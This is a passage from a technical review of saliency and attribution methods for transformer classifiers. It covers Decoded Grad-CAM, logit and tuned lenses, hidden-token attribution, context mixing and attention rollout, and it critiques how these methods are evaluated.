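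Hou and Castanon reply that methods such as Shapley values and occlusion measure how predictions change when tokens change, so they are nearly optimised for the hiding test, and that they need many forward passes per text. Both points are fair, but the first doesn't make the Shapley ranking wrong. If the purpose of a saliency map is to find the words whose removal changes the decision, a method that measures this directly has a natural advantage.

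### Words that count for only one class

The second test, token overlap, measures how much the important words differ between classes. Hou and Castanon add up each token's scores over all texts with the same predicted class and give more weight to tokens that are rare in a sample of 50,000 Wikipedia articles. They then take the top $k$ tokens for each class and, for each pair of classes, count the tokens that appear in both lists. The overlap is the sum of these counts divided by $k$ times the number of pairs.

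With the top 50 tokens on SST-2, layer 7 had no overlap between positive and negative. The plain gradient had three shared tokens, the noisy average six and IG five, including "stupid" and "tedious". On AG News, World and Sports had no token in common at layer 6 but 20 with Shapley values, mostly weekdays, news agencies and fragments of place names. Layer 6 was not entirely clean either. World and Business shared six tokens, among them "Reuters" and "ASHINGTON", a piece of the capitalised WASHINGTON that opens many agency reports. (The appendix prints the same 16 Shapley tokens for World and Business as for World and Sci/Tech, which looks like a copying error.)

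Low overlap makes an explanation easier to read, but it doesn't make it faithful. If the classifier relies on "Reuters", a correct map should show that word, whichever classes it appears in. A list of typical words for each topic, compiled without looking at the model, would also have almost no overlap.

The ReLU may also explain part of the result. In a positive review that contains the word "dreadful", the output is very sensitive to that word, so a score that ignores the direction of the effect ranks it highly for the positive class. Decoded Grad-CAM uses the ReLU to set this negative evidence to zero. Grad-CAM at the embeddings has the same ReLU and would have made a good control, but the overlap comparison doesn't include it. The test therefore can't show that the clean lists come from using a deeper layer.

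### Are later layers more informative?

Hou and Castanon expected a clearer, more decision-oriented representation in the later layers alone. They drew on a survey of 150 papers about BERT, which placed word order mainly in the lower layers, syntax in the middle and task-specific information at the end. They conclude that their experiments confirm this expectation.

The best layers, however, were 5 to 8 on SST-2 and 6, 8 and 9 on AG News, which are middle layers in a 12-layer model. Hou and Castanon acknowledge this and explain that a layer's score reflects only the computation above it. The gradient at layer 7, for example, depends on the computation in layers 8 to 12, which they consider the later layers that matter.

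This describes the gradient reasonably well, but the scores at the embeddings also reflect layers 8 to 12. Moving up to layer 7 adds no information about those layers and only leaves out layers 1 to 7. Leaving out more layers doesn't always help, since layer 11 isn't among the best layers on either dataset. One likely reason is that the scores concentrate at the readout position as depth grows, leaving less for the words. Gradient × activation also combines the gradient with the hidden state at layer 7, which layers 1 to 7 produced.

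A simpler explanation for the gain is that the gradient passes through fewer layers. Between the output and the embeddings of RoBERTa-base, it passes through 12 attention blocks and 24 normalisations, which Ali and colleagues showed distort gradient × activation. A score at layer 7 avoids seven layers of that distortion. Ali and colleagues' correction improved word rankings at the input, but Hou and Castanon did not test it at the embeddings. Layer 7 may be a better place to measure than the embeddings without being a more informative layer.

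An experiment in the appendix suggests the same conclusion. Hou and Castanon replaced Grad-CAM with the Simple gradient and decoded layers 5, 6 and 7. On SST-2, all three layers did better than the Simple baseline, though that baseline again came from the larger model. Results on AG News were mixed.

| Simple gradient on AG News | Revealing | Hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0.883 | 0.765 |
| Layer 5, decoded | 0.866 | 0.762 |
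| Layer 6, decoded | 0.891 | 0.716 |
| Layer 7, decoded | 0.847 | 0.774 |

Layer 6 scores better than the embeddings on both tests. Layer 7 scores worse on both, while layer 5 scores worse on the revealing test and only 0.003 better on the hiding test. The plain gradient at the embeddings also scores better on both tests than Decoded Grad-CAM at layers 8 and 9, two of the three best layers on this dataset, though it is unclear from the appendix which size of RoBERTa produced this baseline. On AG News, changing the method at the embeddings improved the scores about as much as moving to a deeper layer.

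Hou and Castanon picked the best layers by their curves on the same texts they used to compare methods, and the best of a dozen noisy results tends to look better than it is. A fair comparison would pick the layer on one set of texts and test it on another. For SST-2 this probably doesn't threaten the main result, because four neighbouring layers all beat the embeddings, by at least 0.035 for revealing and 0.053 for hiding. The exact peak is much less certain, because layers 6 and 7 differ by only 0.013 for revealing and 0.008 for hiding. An accuracy of 85 per cent measured on 872 sentences has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, although the error of a difference between two layers is smaller when both use the same sentences.

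The most informative layer also differs between datasets. Layer 7 is the best layer on SST-2 but is not among the best on AG News, although layers 6 and 8 are. The model design was the same, so the ranking of layers must depend on the task, the fine-tuning or chance.

### Can one head decode every layer?

Pretraining fits the language-model head to the output of the last layer only. Decoded Grad-CAM applies that head to layer 7, so it relies on the hidden states there representing words in roughly the same way as the final ones.

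Hou and Castanon base their argument for this on the form of self-attention. An attention head outputs $AXW_V$, where $X$ holds the input vectors, $A$ the attention weights and $W_V$ the value matrix, so each output is a weighted combination of the inputs. They describe a whole layer, and any stack of layers, as approximately such a combination too. This puts all hidden states in one $K$-dimensional space. Because pretraining covers so much text, the language-modeling head should have learned the general map from that space to the vocabulary, which would make it a "universal decoder". Fine-tuning changes the weights little, so the map should still hold for the classifier. Hou and Castanon call the central step of this argument a conjecture, both in the paper and in their conference slides.

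The weak point is that vectors with the same number of entries can use those entries differently. The matrix $W_V$ in their formula can rearrange the entries freely. Suppose a layer swapped the two entries of every vector in the toy model and the next layer swapped them back. The output would not change, but a head applied to the vectors in between would give wrong results. In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the blogger nostalgebraist made the same point with rotations and gave two reasons why trained models might avoid this. Residual connections carry each vector forward unchanged unless a layer adds to it. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) is more sceptical, noting that only the last layers have to match the output matrix, while earlier ones can store a concept along any convenient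 direction.

The best direct evidence for the conjecture comes from a paper that predates the method, *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* (Kao, Wu and colleagues, 2020). It applied BERT's pretrained head to every layer and measured how often the head's top prediction matched the input token at that position. On SST-2, accuracy was above 80 per cent at the intermediate layers of most models, and two other datasets gave similar results. At layers 8 and 9, the head recovered every token of one example sentence. Fine-tuning affected only the last few layers, which supports the second part of the argument. The head was less accurate on the embeddings and on BERT-large, the 24-layer version. Since BERT-large has the same residual connections and normalisation as the smaller model, Kao and colleagues doubt that these alone explain the head's accuracy elsewhere.

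This success may be a problem for Decoded Grad-CAM. If the head returns each position's own word with a probability near one, $D_l$ is almost the identity matrix, and in a text without repeated words the decoded scores are almost the same as the layer's ordinary scores. Almost no credit moves from the position of "film" back to "dull". Kao and colleagues report only the head's top choice, so the probability given to other words in the text is unknown. If it is large, decoding does change the map, but the new map's accuracy depends on whether those probabilities measure contributions.

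There is good reason to doubt that they do. The probability of "dull" at a position indicates how closely the hidden state resembles a final hidden state for "dull". A hidden state can take the negative tone from "dull" without resembling that word at all, and may look more like "boring". In Kao and colleagues' example, the head returned "sad" at layer 12 where the input had "bitter". Decoded Grad-CAM would drop whatever share of the score went to "sad", because the word isn't in the sentence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, raises a similar objection to decoding hidden states in general, which is that the decoded tokens are a correlation and the method doesn't test what role they play in the model's computation.

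Hou and Castanon compare their decoded layers only with undecoded embeddings. An obvious control would be Grad-CAM at layers 5 to 8 without decoding. If the undecoded scores at layer 7 were just as good, the improvement would come from the layer, and the head would be unnecessary.

Predicting a hidden word is harder for the head than recovering a visible one. In *Jump to Conclusions*, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) masked one word in each of several thousand Wikipedia sentences and read the masked position at every layer of a 24-layer BERT. In the first ten layers, the head's top choice almost never matched the model's final prediction. When a learned matrix first translated the hidden state into final-layer form, the match rate rose to between 8 and 52 per cent, depending on the layer and how strictly they counted matches. For "aldridge had shoulder surgery in" followed by a mask,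 direct reading at layer 12 gave "cyclist" and "emergencies", while the translated state gave "2009" and "2008". The model's final predictions were months. Kao and colleagues' test also failed on a BERT of this size, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Neither study tested RoBERTa-base, the model behind the layer 7 result.

### Lenses for text generators

Researchers have studied the same shortcut more closely in text generators, where it is called the logit lens. It skips the remaining layers and multiplies a middle layer's normalised hidden state by the output matrix. In GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that the decoded guesses become more sensible with depth and often approach the final prediction well before the last layer. Early layers sometimes gave nonsense and sometimes simple guesses about the next word, but the decoded results "almost never look like the input". Decoded Grad-CAM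 would work badly on such a model because the method has to place its weights on input words, so it needs a head that reconstructs the input, like the one in BERT or RoBERTa.

The logit lens also fails to give plausible predictions for several generators, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo, according to Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, its top prediction in more than half the layers is often the input token. Even where the lens works, it can systematically favour certain words. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average word distribution differed from that of the final layer by about 4 to 5 bits at most layers, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of a small and a large model from the same family.

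Their remedy, the tuned lens, learns a translation for each layer. With $W_U$ for the output matrix, it computes

$$\text{logits}_l=\text{LayerNorm}(A_lh_l+b_l)\,W_U$$

Training adjusts the matrix $A_l$ and the vector $b_l$ so that the result matches the model's final output as closely as possible, while the model stays fixed. The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens across the models tested and had much less bias. Translators trained on LLaMA 13B also worked well on Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from it, which again suggests that fine-tuning leaves the middle layers largely intact.

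A tuned lens for RoBERTa would probably not fix the decoding step. It would be trained to predict the model's final output at the same position, which for visible text is mostly the input word. A better lens would therefore bring $D_l$ closer to the identity matrix. In generators, this training target causes a different problem. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* reports the criticism that the tuned lens tends to jump to the final answer and skip the intermediate concepts in a hidden state. Belrose and colleagues also designed the lens mainly for models that normalise before each part of a layer, whereas BERT and RoBERTa normalise afterwards.

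*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduces the newest alternative, the Jacobian lens, which avoids training on the final answer. It replaces all layers above $l$ with a single matrix. This matrix is the derivative of the final hidden states, at the same and later positions, with respect to the hidden state at layer $l$, averaged over a thousand prompts. The Jacobian lens gave meaningful words at layers of Anthropic's Claude models where the logit lens did not, but its results in roughly the first third of the model were mostly noise.

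The Jacobian lens doesn't work everywhere either. *J Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* (2026), by a self-described beginner, compared it with the logit lens on two small GPT-2 models. The Jacobian lens was worse at recovering the model's own prediction at all 11 layers tested in one model and at 22 of 23 in the other. The test averaged over at most 150 texts, and the plain logit lens does unusually well on GPT-2. Still, which decoder works evidently depends on the model and the layer. This makes decoded scores a less reliable way to compare layers, since a layer can rank low simply because the head decodes it badly.

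### What later work took up

Later researchers also scored hidden layers, but mostly used more than one. Mersha and Kalita (2026), in *Explainable AI*, credit Hou and Castanon with finding layers rich in saliency, but object that their method doesn't show how relevance develops across the network. Mersha and Kalita instead compute IG at every layer and combine the results. *Contrast-CAT* (2025), a method for text classifiers, also uses the hidden states of all layers, on the grounds that different layers hold different kinds of meaning.

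Two other papers also study particular layers, but without using the decoder. *Towards Explainability of SLMs by investigating Token Level Activation* (2026) measures how strongly each token activates layer 8 of BERT-base, and argues that research has neglected layers 6 to 9. *ScopeSAE* (2026) computes gradient × activation at every layer of a text generator and normalises the scores across layers to find the most relevant layer for each token. It treats high-scoring layers as critical for the prediction, although gradient × activation can be zero at a layer that matters a great deal.

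Mersha and Kalita, like *Contrast-CAT*, return to assigning each position's score to the word that entered there. Hou and Castanon introduced their decoder because they thought that positions no longer corresponded to their input words after the first layer.

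## Does a position in a deep layer still stand for its input word?

A position in a deep layer only partly stands for its input word. Its hidden state usually still reveals which word entered there, but in BERT that state depends mostly on the other words. A high score at position 5 of layer 9 is therefore not a score for the fifth word.

In the "dull film" model, "film" scores 0.55 after one layer, but 0.4 of that comes from "dull". Printing 0.55 above "film" therefore credits the word with more than three times its own contribution of 0.15. In a second layer, attention would average vectors that are already mixtures, so the contributions would be harder to separate.

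### How much of a word remains at its position

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, introduced Hidden Token Attribution to measure this mixing. The method uses the gradient of a hidden state instead of the gradient of the model's output. For the input vector $x_i$ and the hidden state $h_j^l$ at position $j$ of layer $l$, the share of word $i$ is

$$c_{i,j}^l=\frac{\left\lVert \partial h_j^l/\partial x_i\right\rVert_2}{\sum_k\left\lVert \partial h_j^l/\partial x_k\right\rVert_2}$$

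The derivative describes how the hidden state at position $j$ would respond to small changes in the embedding of word $i$. Its norm gives the size of this response as a single nonnegative number, and dividing by the sum makes the shares add up to one. The formula doesn't depend on a class or task, so it works on a pretrained model without a classifier.

Brunner and colleagues applied it to the 12-layer BERT-base on 408 examples from a collection of paraphrases, with 58 tokens on average.

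| | Layer 1 | Layer 6 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of the position's own word | 30.6% | 14.4% | 10.7% |
| Positions where another word has a larger share | 0% | 18% | 30% |

An equal division among 58 tokens would give each 1.7 per cent, so a median of 10.7 per cent is still about six times an equal share. A token's own share depends on the length of the text, and was slightly larger at every layer on a dataset with 11 tokens per sentence. In the last layer, nouns, verbs and adjectives also keep more of their own input than determiners and prepositions do.

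Most of the context comes from nearby words, and the closest neighbours contribute the most at every depth, although distant words contribute more in later layers. In one example about a pie business that "doesn't fit" a company's growth strategy, the position of "fit" draws on its neighbours at first, then more on "strategy" and on the same verb in the paraphrase. The CLS position is an exception. It takes most of its context from around SEP, the token that separates the two sentences, probably because BERT's pretraining included judging whether one sentence follows another.

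Other measures give quite different amounts of mixing. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) writes the output of an attention block, including its residual connection and normalisation, as a sum of vectors from each position. It then compares the length of the part from other positions with that of the part from the position itself. By this measure, other positions account for an average of 18.8 per cent in BERT-base and 16.2 per cent in RoBERTa-base, whereas attention weights alone would suggest 97.1 and 95.8 per cent.

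Small amounts of mixing in each layer can add up to a lot. If a position kept 81.2 per cent of its previous state in each of 12 layers, about 8 per cent of the original would remain, which is close to the 10.7 per cent from Hidden Token Attribution, a gradient method. But after one layer, the same calculation gives 81 per cent, while Hidden Token Attribution gives 30.6. The percentages depend on what each method measures. Kobayashi and colleagues leave out the feed-forward network and compare the vectors that the block adds up, whereas the gradient also includes changes in the attention weights themselves. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) adds that the vector in the residual connection already contains context from earlier layers, so what a late block preserves isn't the original word.

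### Why a word can be recognisable but contribute little

Brunner and colleagues also tried to recover each input word from its hidden state. They trained a linear map from one layer's hidden states to the input vectors, then found the input vector in the same text that was closest to the map's output. Measuring closeness by angle, they recovered 93 per cent of tokens at the last layer, whereas random guessing would recover 1.7 per cent.

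Recovering the input word gets harder with depth. Up to layer 4, the search works well even without a trained map because hidden states stay close to their inputs, but its success without the map then falls steadily. At layer 6, the trained map still recovers more than 82 per cent of input words, so its error rate is below the 18 per cent of positions where another word has the largest share. Recovery also depends on the distance measure. With ordinary straight-line distance, a small nonlinear network recovered 82 per cent at layer 11.

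The task is easier than recovering a word from the whole vocabulary, since the search covers only the tokens of one text. The input vectors also include position embeddings, so any position information left in a hidden state can help identify its word. Brunner and colleagues doubt that position explains the result, because earlier research found that BERT discards much of its position information after layer 3.

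The input word can often be recovered from a position even when its share of the contribution there is low. At layer 12, another word contributes more than the original at 30 per cent of positions, but recovery fails at only 7 per cent. The original word is therefore recoverable without being the largest contributor at no fewer than 23 per cent of positions.

One reason is that a word can be the closest match to a hidden state without supplying most of it. Suppose ten words have embeddings of length 1 at right angles to one another, and a hidden state is the sum of 0.19 times its own word's embedding and 0.09 times each of the other nine. The other nine supply 81 per cent of the total weight, but the hidden state is still closest to its own word.

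A trained map can also detect a weak signal. If one entry of the hidden state encodes only the original word, with values around 0.1, and the other entries encode context, with values around 5, a linear map can ignore the context and recover the word perfectly.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, in text generators with a standard decoder, different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states at the last position. They found no two prompts with the same state in billions of comparisons across six models. In principle, the hidden state at that position identifies every word of the prompt, including words that barely affect the next token, so being able to recover a word from it is not evidence that the word contributed much.

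A word can also be recoverable from a position where it was never the input. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) tested language models on text split into single characters. Between 51.1 and 96.8 per cent of the usual word tokens could still be recovered from the hidden states, depending on the model and dataset. The models had assembled these words from several positions. The same caution applies to decoding with the language-model head, which can show that a word is present but not how much it contributed.

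### Attention in deep layers connects mixtures

Attention weights in layer 10 apply to hidden states, though attention maps typically label these with the input words. *Telling BERT's Full Story* (Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer, 2020) measured how misleading those labels are. For each attention head in pretrained BERT-base, the paper compared the attention weights with two sets of gradient shares, one for the hidden states that enter the head and one for the original input tokens. It used 1,800 examples of at most 64 tokens.

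Attention closely matched attribution to the previous layer. The average correlation was above 0.7 in all but two heads, and above 0.85 in 90 per cent of heads. Attention matched attribution to the input much less closely. After only four layers, the correlation was below 0.5 for most heads, and in the last four layers the median was below 0.25.

The good match with the previous layer, which Pascual and colleagues treat as a validation of Hidden Token Attribution, is weak evidence because the formula nearly guarantees it. A head's output is $\sum_i a_{ij}W_Vh_i$, where $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight on position $i$. If the weights were constant, the derivative with respect to $h_i$ would be $a_{ij}W_V$, and its norm would be $a_{ij}$ times the same number for every position, so the gradient shares would equal the attention weights. The test shows that changes in the weights have little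 effect within one head, but it can't show that the shares remain accurate across many layers with feed-forward networks and normalisation.

Mixing also changes what an attention pattern means. BERT's heads attend mostly to earlier positions in early layers and mostly to later positions in later layers. But when measured at the input, the contributions of earlier and later words are much more even after layer 4, because the later positions already contain information from the words before them.

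The SEP token is the clearest case. Many heads put most of their attention on SEP, which has no meaning of its own. Pascual and colleagues traced these heads back to the input in individual examples and found contributions from across the text. They conclude that BERT stores general context at the SEP positions and that later heads retrieve it. A high saliency score at SEP in a middle layer may therefore reflect many ordinary words.

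It is less certain how much these heads retrieve, because a head's attention weights always add up to one, even when its output has little effect. Brunner and colleagues also found that in texts longer than 64 tokens, a BERT head can produce exactly the same output from different attention weights. When they removed the part of the weights that doesn't affect the output, the peak of attention on SEP in the middle layers disappeared. Pascual and colleagues avoided this problem by using short texts, so their account of SEP may not hold for long ones.

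### What a high score can stand for

The scores of a probe show what such positions can hold. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a sentence from a model's hidden states. Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021), in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, trained one for each layer of BERT-base on the average of all hidden states except the one at CLS. They then scored every position with

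$$s_i=\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_{\text{avg}}}\cdot h_i$$

where $y$ is the probability of the correct answer. Because the probe reads an average, every position has the same gradient, and the scores differ only because the hidden states do. The last layer therefore gets a full map, unlike in a classifier that reads only CLS.

The positions with high scores were often ones that a reader would consider uninformative:

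| What the probe predicts | Accuracy at layers 1 and 12 | Positions with high scores |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words in the sentence | 0.91, 0.44 | SEP and the full stop, in higher layers |
| Whether the object is singular or plural | 0.82, 0.83 | Articles and the ending "s" |
| Tense of the main verb | 0.87, 0.89 | The endings "ed" and "s" |
| Whether two neighbouring words have changed places | 0.57, 0.89 | The two swapped words |
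| Whether two clauses have changed places | 0.55, 0.72 | "and" and "but" |

"The glass broke and i cut myself" makes more sense than "i cut myself and the glass broke", though both sentences contain the same words and "and" has the same embedding apart from its position. When the clauses swapped places, the hidden state at "and" or "but" changed considerably, while those of other words hardly changed. A high score at "and" therefore reflects the order of events in the whole sentence, which a map that highlights the word "and" would not show.

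Mohebbi and colleagues retrained the probes on a tenth of the data to check whether the probes had created these patterns. The new probes' scores correlated with the old ones at 0.60 to 0.84 on average, depending on the task. The patterns are fairly stable, but they show which information a probe can find, and BERT may not use the same information in its own predictions. The lists of top tokens include only frequent tokens, so a rare word with a high score could not appear.

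Gradient scores for the model's own predictions show the same movement of information. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* masked the verb in sentences such as "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne". The model has to choose "do" over "does", and only "pictures" determines the answer. In deeper layers, a probe was better at reading singular or plural from the masked position, while three gradient methods gave "pictures" a smaller share of the total score. The rank correlations between these two trends ranged from −0.77 to −1.00.

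The paper concludes that gradient methods are unreliable for analysing individual layers. Another explanation is that, in any such model, scores shift with depth towards the position from which the prediction is read, which here is the masked position. If so, a falling score is correct for the position of "pictures" and would be wrong only if taken as a score for the word itself, which matters as much as before.

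### Integrated Gradients from one layer to the next

*LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) measures mixing one layer at a time using Layer-wise Integrated Gradients, which applies IG to a single layer, with the incoming hidden states as the input and the outgoing state at one position as the output. CA-LIG, despite its name, is a different method that explains a classifier's decisions.

The outgoing state is a vector, so Suzuki and colleagues reduce it to a single number, its distance from the state that the baseline would produce:

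$$\mathcal L_j(\alpha)=\left\lVert h_j^{l+1}(\alpha)-h_j^{l+1}(0)\right\rVert_2$$

Here $\alpha$ is the point on the path from the baseline, as in ordinary IG. By completeness, the scores of the incoming positions add up to the final distance, so dividing each score by that distance gives the position's share.

One baseline sets all incoming states to zero. The other sets every position to the incoming state of the target position $j$, so the path adds only what makes the other positions different from $j$. Position $j$ doesn't change along this path, so its share is always zero. Suzuki and colleagues propose estimating the missing share from either the zero-baseline scores or the attention weights.

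The choice makes a large difference even in the toy model. The table divides up the hidden state at "film" after the layer, and its last row divides up the score for "negative".

| | "dull" | "film" |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Token Attribution | 25% | 75% |
| LIG, zero baseline | 23% | 77% |
| LIG, baseline from "film" | 100% | 0% |
| Contribution to the score for "negative" | 73% | 27% |

Suzuki and colleagues used BERT-base and 1,700 sentences from the Penn Treebank to test whether the shares for a layer agree with those for its parts. For each head, they multiplied each position's share in the head's output by the head's share in the outgoing state, then added up the products over all heads. They then measured the distance between these totals and the shares for the whole layer, where zero would be a perfect match.

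The best match, with a distance of 0.214, used the target position as the baseline for both the whole layer and the attention heads. The best distance was 0.769 with a zero baseline for the whole layer, and 0.784 with the target position as the baseline and an estimated own share. Suzuki and colleagues warn that these three figures are not comparable, because each uses a different reference. Within each group, the attention baseline mattered more than the baseline for the rest of the layer, which changed the result by about 0.001 at most. The setting that produced 0.214 also fixes the position's own share at zero, so it can't show how much of a position's own state survives the layer.

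Suzuki and colleagues also describe a shift from local to global mixing, based on one sentence about a firm's falling income. Near the input, each position draws mainly on itself and its neighbours. Around layer 4, "The firm's drop in net" draws increasingly on the distant phrase "a decline of 19%". From layers 9 to 11, the contributions spread more evenly over the sentence. They present this as a qualitative reading and did not measure it on more sentences. It is consistent with Brunner and colleagues' results, where distant words contributed more in deeper layers, although nearby words still contributed the most. The LIG maps also connect each position only to positions one layer below, so an even spread at layer 11 is over hidden states that already mix information from several words.

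### What a gradient norm can and cannot show

The norm of a gradient measures sensitivity, so it can show that a hidden state responds more to small changes in one word than in another. The norm is exactly zero when no path through the network connects the word to the hidden state.

The formula leaves out the word's own vector, so it does not measure how much of the hidden state the word supplied. In the toy model, doubling the embedding of "dull" would double what it adds to the hidden state at "film", but the shares would stay at 25 and 75 per cent. The norm also does not account for which directions of the hidden state the output depends on. "Dull" has a share of 25 per cent in the table but supplies 73 per cent of the score for "negative", because its embedding fits the readout weights much better.

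Experiments on larger models also show that almost all the information needed to predict the next token can lie outside a hidden state's most sensitive directions. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, identified the 128 directions in which a middle layer's hidden state had the largest loss gradients. In three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, these directions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the squared gradient in the sample. Removing them changed the distribution over the next token by only 0.06 to 0.20 nats (a unit of difference between probability distributions), while keeping only these directions changed it by 5 to 10 nats.

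Part of this gap probably arises because 128 directions are a small fraction of a hidden state with thousands of entries. Bell estimated the directions for these models from only 200 texts, and the two halves of the sample gave different directions. In GPT-2 models, by contrast, keeping the 128 directions did less harm than removing them. How far sensitivity and content differ therefore depends on the model.

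### Tracing a layer's scores back to the words

An obvious remedy is to compute scores at a deep layer and then pass them back to the words that produced each hidden state. For gradients, the chain rule does this exactly:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}=\sum_j\left(\frac{\partial h_j^l}{\partial x_i}\right)^{\!T}\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j^l}$$

The left-hand side is the ordinary gradient at the input, and the equation holds for every layer $l$. Exact tracing therefore gives the same word scores from layer 3, layer 9 or any other layer. It also brings back any distortion from the lower layers. If Hou and Castanon got better rankings from layer 7 because the gradient had passed through fewer normalisations, tracing it back to the input would remove that advantage.

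The individual terms of the sum are more useful than the total. Each term, multiplied by the embedding of word $i$, estimates how much of that word's effect passes through position $j$. These estimates form a table with a row for each word and a column for each position. Layer conductance contains the same kind of product, averaged along a path from the baseline.

Multiplying each position's score by its Hidden Token Attribution shares would take less computation. In the toy model, this gives "dull" 0.14 (25 per cent of 0.55) and "film" 0.41, but the correct values are 0.4 and 0.15. The approximation puts the words in the wrong order because a word's share of a hidden state can differ from its share of the decision.

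*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) traces hidden states back to the input words without gradients. Its method, ALTI, starts from the same sum of vectors as Kobayashi and colleagues, but gives a vector more weight the closer it is to the total. It then multiplies the resulting matrices from layer to layer, as attention rollout does with attention weights.

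On SST-2 with BERT, removing the words that ALTI ranked highest lowered the predicted probability by 0.317 on average, compared with 0.223 for the best gradient method, a version of IG. The drop was only 0.134 when Ferrando and colleagues kept the multiplication across layers but measured contributions by vector length, so the choice of local measure matters a great deal. Errors in measuring single layers evidently don't cancel out across layers.

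ALTI also does not use the classifier on top of the model, so its map is the same for "positive" and "negative". The map shows which words formed the final CLS state, and the removal test suggests that these are often the words that matter for the decision. ALTI multiplies the contributions of all the layers, so it produces a merged map that does not explain any single layer.

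## How is relevance from all layers merged into one map?

Most merging methods make a table for each layer of how much each position takes from every other position, then multiply the tables. The product traces information along every route from the words to the readout position, so it gives scores for the words rather than for the mixed hidden states of a deep layer. These methods differ mainly in how they fill in the tables. AttnLRP instead passes the output score back through the network, and MACS multiplies attention weights one position at a time.

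### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced attention rollout to trace attention back to the input. It needs only the attention weights, averaged over the heads of each layer. Let $V_l$ hold the vectors of all positions at layer $l$ and $W_l$ the attention weights. In a simplified layer with only attention and a residual connection,

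$$V_{l+1}=V_l+W_lV_l=(W_l+I)\,V_l$$

The identity matrix $I$ stands for the residual connection. Each row of $W_l+I$ adds up to two, so Abnar and Zuidema halve it and multiply the results over all $L$ layers:

$$\hat A_l=0.5\,W_l+0.5\,I,\qquad R=\hat A_L\,\hat A_{L-1}\cdots\hat A_1$$

The merged map is the row of $R$ that belongs to the readout position.

Take the three tokens CLS, "dull" and "film" and a model with two layers. In layer 1, CLS puts weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 on the three tokens, "dull" puts 0, 0.8 and 0.2, and "film" puts 0, 0.6 and 0.4. With the allowance for the residual connection, the table is

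$$\hat A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.1&0.3\\0&0.9&0.1\\0&0.3&0.7\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose CLS has the same attention weights in layer 2, so its row there is again (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). Its row in the product is then

$$0.6\,(0.6,\,0.1,\,0.3)+0.1\,(0,\,0.9,\,0.1)+0.3\,(0,\,0.3,\,0.7)=(0.36,\,0.24,\,0.40)$$

The 0.24 for "dull" is the sum of three routes. Information from the word reaches CLS in layer 1 (0.06), reaches it in layer 2 from the word's own position (0.09), and reaches it through the position of "film" (0.09). The attention weights of the last layer alone would make "film" three times as important as "dull", whereas rollout reduces the ratio to five to three.

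Rollout gives attention and the residual connection equal weight so that each row adds up to one, but this split is not based on measurement. Kobayashi and colleagues found that other positions supply only about 19 per cent of an attention block's output in BERT-base, so rollout probably mixes information between positions far too much in that model. Rollout also leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward networks, and it produces the same map for every class.

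Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer encoder that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and recorded the change in the correct answer's probability. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the last layer's attention from CLS and 0.71 with rollout. But the correlation with first-layer attention was already 0.69, so much of rollout's gain over the last layer only recovers information that attention loses in later layers. On DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, neither method had a correlation above 0.13 with input gradients on SST-2.

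The same paper proposed attention flow, which treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and calculates the maximum flow from a hidden state to each word. It did slightly better than rollout in some tests, but the computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the text length.

Stopping the product at layer $l$ gives a rollout map for that layer, with a row for every position. The final map doesn't show the layers separately, and its differences between words tend to shrink as the number of layers grows.

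### Weighting attention by the gradient of a class

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, make the merged map class-specific. For each attention weight, they compute the gradient of the class score and a relevance score from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). They multiply the two, set negative products to zero, average over the heads and add the identity matrix for the residual connection. They then multiply the resulting matrices across layers, as in rollout.

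In *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021), the same three researchers replaced the LRP score with the attention weight itself. This simplified the method and let them extend it to models in which text attends to images. With $A_l$ for the attention weights, $\nabla A_l$ for their gradients and $\mathbb E_h$ for the average over heads, the rule is

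$$\bar A_l=\mathbb E_h\big[(\nabla A_l\odot A_l)^+\big],\qquad R\leftarrow R+\bar A_l R$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $R$ starts as the identity matrix. After two layers, $R=(I+\bar A_2)(I+\bar A_1)$, so $R$ is still a product of one matrix per layer.

The table shows a single head in layer 2 of the example, with invented gradients. For "positive", the gradients have the opposite sign.

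| Attention from CLS | to "dull" | to "film" |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Gradient for "negative" | 2 | −1 |
| Product for "negative" | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Kept for "negative" | 0.4 | 0 |
| Kept for "positive" | 0 | 0.6 |

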